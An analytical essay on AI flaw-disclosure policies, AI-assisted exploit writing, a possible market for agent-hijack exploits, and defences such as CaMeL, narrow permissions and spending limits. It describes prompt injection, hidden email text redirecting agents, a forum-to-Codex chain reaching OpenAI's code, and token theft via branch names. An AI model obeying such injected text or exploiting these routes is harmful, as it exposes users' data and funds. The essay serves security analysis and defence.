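Companies cannot fix flaws that nobody tells them about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, and the rest accepted reports without promising money. Companies that make the underlying models were the least likely to lack a reporting channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

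Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Policies accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and *hallucinations*, or false statements by a model, in 1 of 7. Policies almost always accepted flaws described by their result, such as access to another customer's data. So a researcher may do better to report "an outsider can read your customers' files" than "your model is open to prompt injection", even when both describe the same attack.

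The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is less encouraging than it looks, because at most ten of the 264 companies explicitly invited such reports. However, companies may fix AI flaws even if their policies don't mention them. The maker of the coding agent Cursor had no mention of AI flaws in its policy, but it had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

Of the companies that excluded AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrated harm, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five wanted problems they could reproduce. OpenAI argued that problems with a model were not separate flaws it could fix directly. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and these can change, as OpenAI's later bounty for agent hijacks shows.

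Sending a report to the right company can be difficult too. If an injection works on an assistant built by one company around another's model, both may need to act, and so may the makers of every other model it works on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They identified five problems:

- Researchers struggled to find the channels and learn how they worked.
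- Organisations accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them differently.
- Forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and often left out details needed for a repair, such as the exact version of the model.
- Recipients seldom passed reports to others who were affected.
- Most systems gave no guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child abuse images.

The proposed FLARE-AI system classifies a flaw from the researcher's answers to a few questions, then shows only the relevant fields. It produces a standard report that software can read. The researcher can keep the report private or send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and public databases at once.

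The last feature matters most for a stockpile. A researcher who now reports a widely effective attack to one developer may leave it usable against the others. A shared report could make the attack useless against more products, provided the recipients act on it. It would also expose the details to more people before every product is safe. FLARE-AI makes disclosure easier, but it offers no payment to match a broker's.

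### AI joins the search for flaws

In August 2026 the security company XBOW built an exploit chain for Google's Chrome browser in six days. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker run code on the user's Windows computer. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), one researcher directed agents running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and drafted the exploits, while the researcher chose targets and decided which pieces to combine. The AI use cost about $40,000, and Google paid its top Chrome reward of $250,000.

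The six days followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first complete chain had taken two months. The researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, estimated that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the same model, on its most powerful setting, needed little human help to write an exploit for the part of Chrome that processes web pages. That exploit covers only one stage of a chain like XBOW's.

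Defenders have used AI on a larger scale. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Some of the 271 may have been in private stockpiles, in which case the stockpiles' owners lost the use of them without anyone detecting an attack.

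Agents may not need a full description of a bug to exploit it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents reconstructed an exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned, before a public patch existed. Open-source projects often tell a few trusted people about a flaw and ask them to keep it quiet until a fix is ready. Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, thinks this practice cannot last when flaws can be discovered so quickly.

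Exploit sellers already took a risk when they gave buyers hints about a flaw, and AI increases that risk. A buyer with good agents might learn which component an exploit targets, decline the offer and have the agents find the flaw. Sellers would have to reveal less, which would make trust and reputation more important.

### Why stored exploits should expire sooner

When flaws are easier to find, somebody else is more likely to find a stockpiled one. More people can search, each can examine more code, and many use the same few models, which probably lead them to some of the same bugs. Google, for example, already knew about a bug in one version of XBOW's chain. XBOW had built the chain from interchangeable parts and had a spare ready.

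A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Start with RAND's mean exploit life of 6.9 years, and suppose that outsiders now find such flaws k times as fast. If a chain needs n exploits and fails when outsiders expose any one of them, its mean life in years is

6.9 / (k × n)

assuming the risks are constant and independent.

| Increase in rate of discovery | One exploit | Chain of three |
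|---|---|---|
| None | 83 months | 28 months |
| Threefold | 28 months | 9 months |
| Tenfold | 8 months | 3 months |

Nobody has measured k. It could be small for flaws that current models cannot find, and a government with a better private model might stockpile those flaws. The increase may also be temporary. Once Mozilla has fixed the bugs that today's models can find, rediscovery should be harder until a stronger model arrives or programmers introduce new bugs. An exploit that still works after those fixes would be scarcer and could sell for more.

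A stored prompt injection may also stop working because the provider's automated attacker, such as GPT-Red, finds a similar one. As with code, vendors can best protect themselves by searching in ways the provider does not.

### Cheaper attacks and slower repairs

AI shortens an exploit's life, but it also lowers the cost of replacing it. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a Chrome chain once took 24 to 36 months of a skilled researcher's time, which would cost $600,000 to $900,000 at $25,000 a month. Spread over the 28 months in the table, that is $22,000 to $33,000 for each month of use. A new chain costs about $46,000, assuming XBOW's AI charges and a week of one researcher's time. Even if it lasts only three months, that is about $15,000 to $17,000 for each month of use.

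The comparison leaves out XBOW's months of preparation, so it makes the new method look better than it is. But it shows how a shorter useful life for exploits could hurt people who hold them as an investment without hurting those who can keep making new ones. An intelligence service with its own team might store fewer exploits and attack just as often.

Finding a bug is also only part of fixing it. Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding bugs to checking reports, writing patches and releasing them. To adapt their cost model with invented figures, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 possible bugs for $5,000, and 100 are real. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends two hours checking each possible bug, the checking costs $200,000. Each confirmed bug then costs $2,050, and making the AI's search free would save only $50 of that.

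Rediscovering a flaw shortens the useful life of a stockpiled exploit only if someone then fixes the flaw. Large companies can hire more reviewers, but many open-source projects depend on a few people with little money. If reports arrive faster than these projects can handle them, a rediscovered flaw may go unfixed while everyone who holds an exploit for it continues to use it.

Some bounty programmes have responded by closing or restricting entry. Oyama and colleagues describe how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Bugcrowd, whose queue more than quadrupled in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit worthless reports in bulk. GitHub now requires a working demonstration, and the Node.js project turns away newcomers without a record of valid reports. The platform Cantina takes a deposit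 with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

Such rules put off good researchers too, while attackers never have to follow them. Oyama and colleagues modelled the effect as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe bugs. Researchers join a programme until the expected reward for one more only just covers the cost of taking part. A stricter rule raises that cost, so some leave. The company's total cost then changes by

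T × ΔB − savings

where T is the damage when an attacker finds a severe bug first, ΔB is the increase in the number of such bugs, and the savings come from paying fewer bounties and reviewing fewer reports.

In the paper's main example, a new rule cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs nothing, the rule raises the company's costs by about 9%. If reviewing is expensive enough, the savings from handling fewer reports outweigh the added damage. Companies with more to lose from an attack need larger savings to break even. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty whenever the rules change never gains from the rule, because it could reduce the number of reports more cheaply by lowering the bounty.

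The figures are illustrative, and the model probably makes the rules look worse than they are because it leaves out the worthless reports that the rules are meant to stop. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same bugs, which was only partly true of the exploits in RAND's study. That assumption may become more realistic if both sides now use the same AI models.

The entry rules for reporting agent flaws could matter most to people who are good at writing injections but have never reported a software bug. In Gray Swan's contest, a single participant wrote the most widely effective family of attacks. Someone with that skill and no record of valid reports could not submit a flaw to Node.js today but could offer one to a broker, who would judge it by whether it worked.

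## What a market would mean for agents with broad access

A broker who buys a way to hijack agents could sell it to one intelligence service or to hundreds of criminals, and who is at risk would depend on the buyer. Either way, the damage would depend on what the hijacked agent can reach. Hijacking *privileged agents*, whose permissions let them read sensitive data or take harmful actions, would do the most damage.

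### Costly secrets and cheap attacks

The market could resemble the phone exploit trade, with a few buyers paying a lot for secret exploits to use on chosen people. Likely targets include the officials, journalists and activists who already worry about phone spyware, and employees whose agents can reach something unusually valuable, such as an AI company's code or a cryptocurrency exchange's wallets. An attacker may also reach a careful person's files through a less careful colleague whose agent can open them.

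These people would probably get no warning. A filter trained on known attacks may miss a new one, and there are no earlier victims to learn from. Their best hope is that the provider finds the attack in its logs months later and tells them. The most useful defences are therefore those that work against unknown attacks, such as limiting what the agent can reach and keeping strangers' messages away from it.

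In the other market, attackers pay little for hijacks that last days or weeks and use them on as many agents as possible. Anyone whose agent can spend money or read passwords is at risk, especially small firms with no security staff and people running unpatched agents on their own servers. The first victims get no warning, but a provider that sees the same trick in thousands of accounts can block it and alert everyone else. Filters, automatic updates and low default spending limits work well because criminals give up on targets that don't make them money.

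A low success rate protects a single chosen target better than it protects a large group. Anthropic measured a 0.1% success rate for single attempts on Fable 5.1. At that rate, a spy who sent one minister an average attack would almost certainly fail, but a criminal who reached a million agents would hijack about 1,000 of them, unless the provider blocked the attack first.

The cheap market may also be getting cheaper to supply. The security company Xint asked seven publicly available models to find one critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. But Xint sells AI bug-finding and tested only one flaw, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Trend Micro also expects AI-written code to spread similar flaws across unrelated projects,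 which would let attackers reuse one method on many products.

### How researchers reached OpenAI's code

The two markets may not stay separate. In July 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron used cheap, ordinary flaws against a carefully chosen target. As rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe it, the attack had four steps:

1. OpenAI's public help forum let users upload images. A program that decoded some of them had a memory flaw, and a specially made image gave the researchers control of the forum's server.
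2. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A flaw in that sign-in system let the researchers take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had done so, including OpenAI employees.
3. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.
4. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a change request in an internal repository. The change was harmless, and they stopped there.

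The work took less than 72 hours. KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026) explains that the image flaw was already public. The image program's developers had fixed it, but Debian, the operating system underneath the forum software, did not release the fix until 8 August, two weeks after the break-in. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the fix was missing but could not write an exploit that worked against the forum software's standard defences. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and within three hours the model had written an exploit that worked on a test computer. The researchers still chose the target and planned the attack.

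The AI used against OpenAI cost less than $3,000, according to two accounts that differ on what the figure covers. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, applies it to Hacktron's whole campaign, which went on to exploit similar image flaws at Slack, Meta and other companies. GenK's *Ba tin tặc tốn chưa đầy 3.000 USD, dùng Claude đột nhập* (2026) applies it to the OpenAI break-in alone. The figure leaves out the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense. In April, one of the three researchers had spent a week and $2,283 on an exploit chain for the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat app Discord, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*.

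OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. Trent cites a commentator, Theo Jaffee, who guessed that a buyer who wanted the code might have paid 1,000 times as much ($6.5 million), or even $100 million. The lower figure is close to what brokers advertise for an iPhone exploit chain. Nobody made such an offer, but the code was clearly valuable. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

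Later targets had many chances to notice the attacks. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* says some attacks succeeded only after thousands of uploads, and adapting the exploit to a new target took one to three days. The uploads repeatedly crashed the targets' image software. KIberblick reports that, as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed. If companies miss attacks this conspicuous, they are unlikely to catch a spy who sends one message.

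### What Codex's permissions added

Both flaws were outside the model. The researchers gave Codex orders as though they were its owner rather than using prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injection would still have obeyed them.

Codex's connections made the break-in much worse. The forum alone would have given the researchers only the forum's data. The sign-in flaw also gave them access to employees' accounts and chats. The GitHub connection then let them reach the company's code without the employee's GitHub password. They could have reached Slack or email the same way if an employee had connected those. Without that connection, an intruder in an employee's account might eventually find another route to the code, but it would take longer and probably involve more logins that someone could notice.

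It is unclear how much code an attacker could have copied. Hacktron says the flaw could have allowed a dump of OpenAI's private repositories. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, says OpenAI's review found only limited reading of repository records and no confirmed access to Slack messages. Both accounts can be true, because the researchers deliberately avoided sensitive material (Bradbury, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, 2026). Stealing code would have been easier than sabotaging it, because a change request usually needs a colleague's approval before it takes effect, while reading code does not.

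### An expected-loss example

The following figures are an invented illustration. Suppose a company's agent can reach $50 million of assets, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks it and takes everything. The expected loss is the probability times the amount:

0.01 × $50,000,000 = $500,000 a year

If the company's payment system blocks the agent from moving more than $1 million, the expected loss falls to $10,000, even though the model is just as easy to fool. If staff then have to approve 200 larger payments a year, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, the limit costs $10,000 a year and saves $490,000.

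The limit must cover the total paid out, because a thief can make many payments. If it allows $1 million a day and nobody notices the theft for five days, the thief takes $5 million and the expected loss is $50,000. Limits protect secrets less well than money, because a company can restrict how many files an agent opens, but a spy may need only one.

A resale market could raise the 1%. Suppose that figure describes the risk from one group that holds a working exploit, and the seller then supplies the same exploit to others. As with repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent groups succeeds is

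1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Groups holding the exploit | Yearly chance of a hijack | Expected loss, $50 million reachable | Expected loss, $1 million reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | $2.45 million | $49,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $4.78 million | $96,000 |

The table assumes that the exploit works all year, but ten groups would probably expose it sooner than one. If the provider blocked it after a month, the ten groups together would have about a 0.8% chance of success, slightly less than one group with a full year. Resale therefore raises the risk only when it adds attackers faster than it shortens the exploit's life. If a vendor keeps replacing blocked attacks, however, its customers can keep attacking all year.

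Rich targets also raise the price of an exploit. If an attack would succeed one time in ten, a thief could pay up to $5 million for a chance to steal $50 million from a company without a limit, but only $100,000 for a chance to steal $1 million from a company with one. If the exploit costs $1 million, only the company without a limit is worth attacking, so a limit may reduce the chance of an attack as well as the damage. The Binance theft suggests that the price could go very high for the richest targets, which would attract more people to search for exploits.

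One company's limit won't discourage a thief who can use the same exploit elsewhere. If 100 companies each cap their agents at $1 million and the exploit goes unblocked long enough to try on all of them, the thief can still expect to steal $10 million. Limits protect the companies that set them, but the provider has to block a widely effective exploit to make it unprofitable.

### Keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools

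A company can also design an agent so that a fooled model has little power. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails and web pages and picks out details, such as an address, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before every tool call.

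Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. Hidden text in that email cannot add a step such as "forward the inbox", because the program was written before the agent read the email. The text could still supply a false address. A rule might then stop the report from going to someone who isn't allowed to see it, but only if somebody has written one that covers this case.

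CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, though the benchmark doesn't measure the extra work of writing and maintaining the rules.

Isolation reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at each screen before choosing the next step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) describes a design in which a model plans every possible branch of a task before seeing any untrusted content. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended agents, and an attacker could still change what appeared on screen to push the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. These agents were also the easiest kind to hijack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, so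 their users have the most need for isolation even though it currently reduces performance the most.

A simpler rule is never to give one agent all three of the things Willison warns about: access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. EchoLeak required all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the third to cover any action that changes something, and recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of the three.

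How much usefulness an agent loses without one of these powers depends on its job. A coding agent that works only on a company's own code may lose little without web access. An email assistant loses most of its value, because its job is to read strangers' messages, consult private files and reply. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the one that reads strangers' text cannot pass hidden instructions to the other in a summary. An agent with only two of the powers can still do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' text and can delete files can still be tricked into deleting important ones, even if it has no access to secrets.

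### Permissions that are narrow and expire

Much of the damage in the Hacktron case came from permissions broader than the task required. A forum login can identify someone without having access to that person's coding agent. OffSeq says OpenAI responded by narrowing what the sign-in keys allowed and cancelling the affected keys.

Expiry dates on keys help less against a fast attacker. Codex already used short-lived keys for GitHub when the security company BeyondTrust found a way to steal them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The attack hid commands in the name of a code branch, a separate line of work within a project. OpenAI rated the flaw critical, released a first fix within a week of the December 2025 report and added further protections by late January, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical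 Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026). A key that lasts an hour is useless to someone who buys it the next day, but an automated attack may need only a minute. Restricting each key to one repository limits what even a fast attacker can steal with it.

Narrow permissions can slow work and frustrate employees. An agent may stop halfway through a job because it can't open a file, and employees who often run into this will ask for broader access. According to SecurityWeek, BeyondTrust argues that coding agents are "live execution environments" and that security teams should manage the agents' identities accordingly. In practice, that means someone has to review each agent's access regularly and remove what it no longer uses.

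### Human approval

Asking users to approve risky actions is a limited safeguard because people approve most of what they see. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the users were not necessarily careless, but they get into the habit of saying yes.

Suppose a developer sees 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The developer would see a malicious one about once every 200 working days, after approving thousands of good ones. Trend Micro observed that even a careful reader may be unable to judge such a request.

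People may review approval requests more carefully if they receive fewer of them. Anthropic found in 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely within those limits. Approval should work best for rare actions whose consequences are easy to understand, such as a payment to a new recipient. Software outside the model must display the amount and recipient, since a hijacked agent might misdescribe the payment.

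### Wait, or deploy with limits?

Some security advisers recommend against using agents with broad access for now. *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* (2025), from the research firm Gartner, gives companies this advice about one common kind. The case for waiting is that even a small failure rate produces many victims when millions of people use the same agent, and that those victims bear losses the provider mostly avoids. A resale market would strengthen this case, because attackers will put more effort into hijacking agents as the agents gain access to more valuable things.

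The best argument against waiting for a solution is that one may never come. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Pant and colleagues' proof supports that view. People accept some fraud in email and card payments because limits and refunds keep the losses tolerable. Companies could manage agents similarly, and a company that refuses to use them gives up their benefits to avoid a risk it could have reduced fifty-fold with a spending limit.

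Supporters of deployment with limits can cite the safeguards that let Anthropic release Claude in Chrome to all paying customers. But limits tend to loosen over time, and the same release removed the need to approve each action. Each new connection also makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI knows as much about these risks as any company, yet an employee's Codex account still provided a path from a public forum to OpenAI's private code. Critics can reasonably doubt that an ordinary business would do better.

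The best answer to that objection is to put limits where users and agents cannot loosen them. A bank can enforce a spending cap whatever the agent asks for, and GitHub can refuse to open a repository that the agent's key doesn't cover. An administrator could still raise the cap, but would have to do so deliberately and record the decision.

Deploying agents with limits is easier to justify when losses are capped or reversible, as with small purchases and code changes that a colleague reviews. Waiting makes more sense when one successful attack could do serious harm, such as exposing a journalist's sources or stealing an AI company's most valuable code. Payment limits don't prevent such harm, and the likely attacker is a patient buyer in the market for expensive exploits. People with secrets like these could still use agents, but any agent that reads strangers' messages should not have access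 to the secrets.
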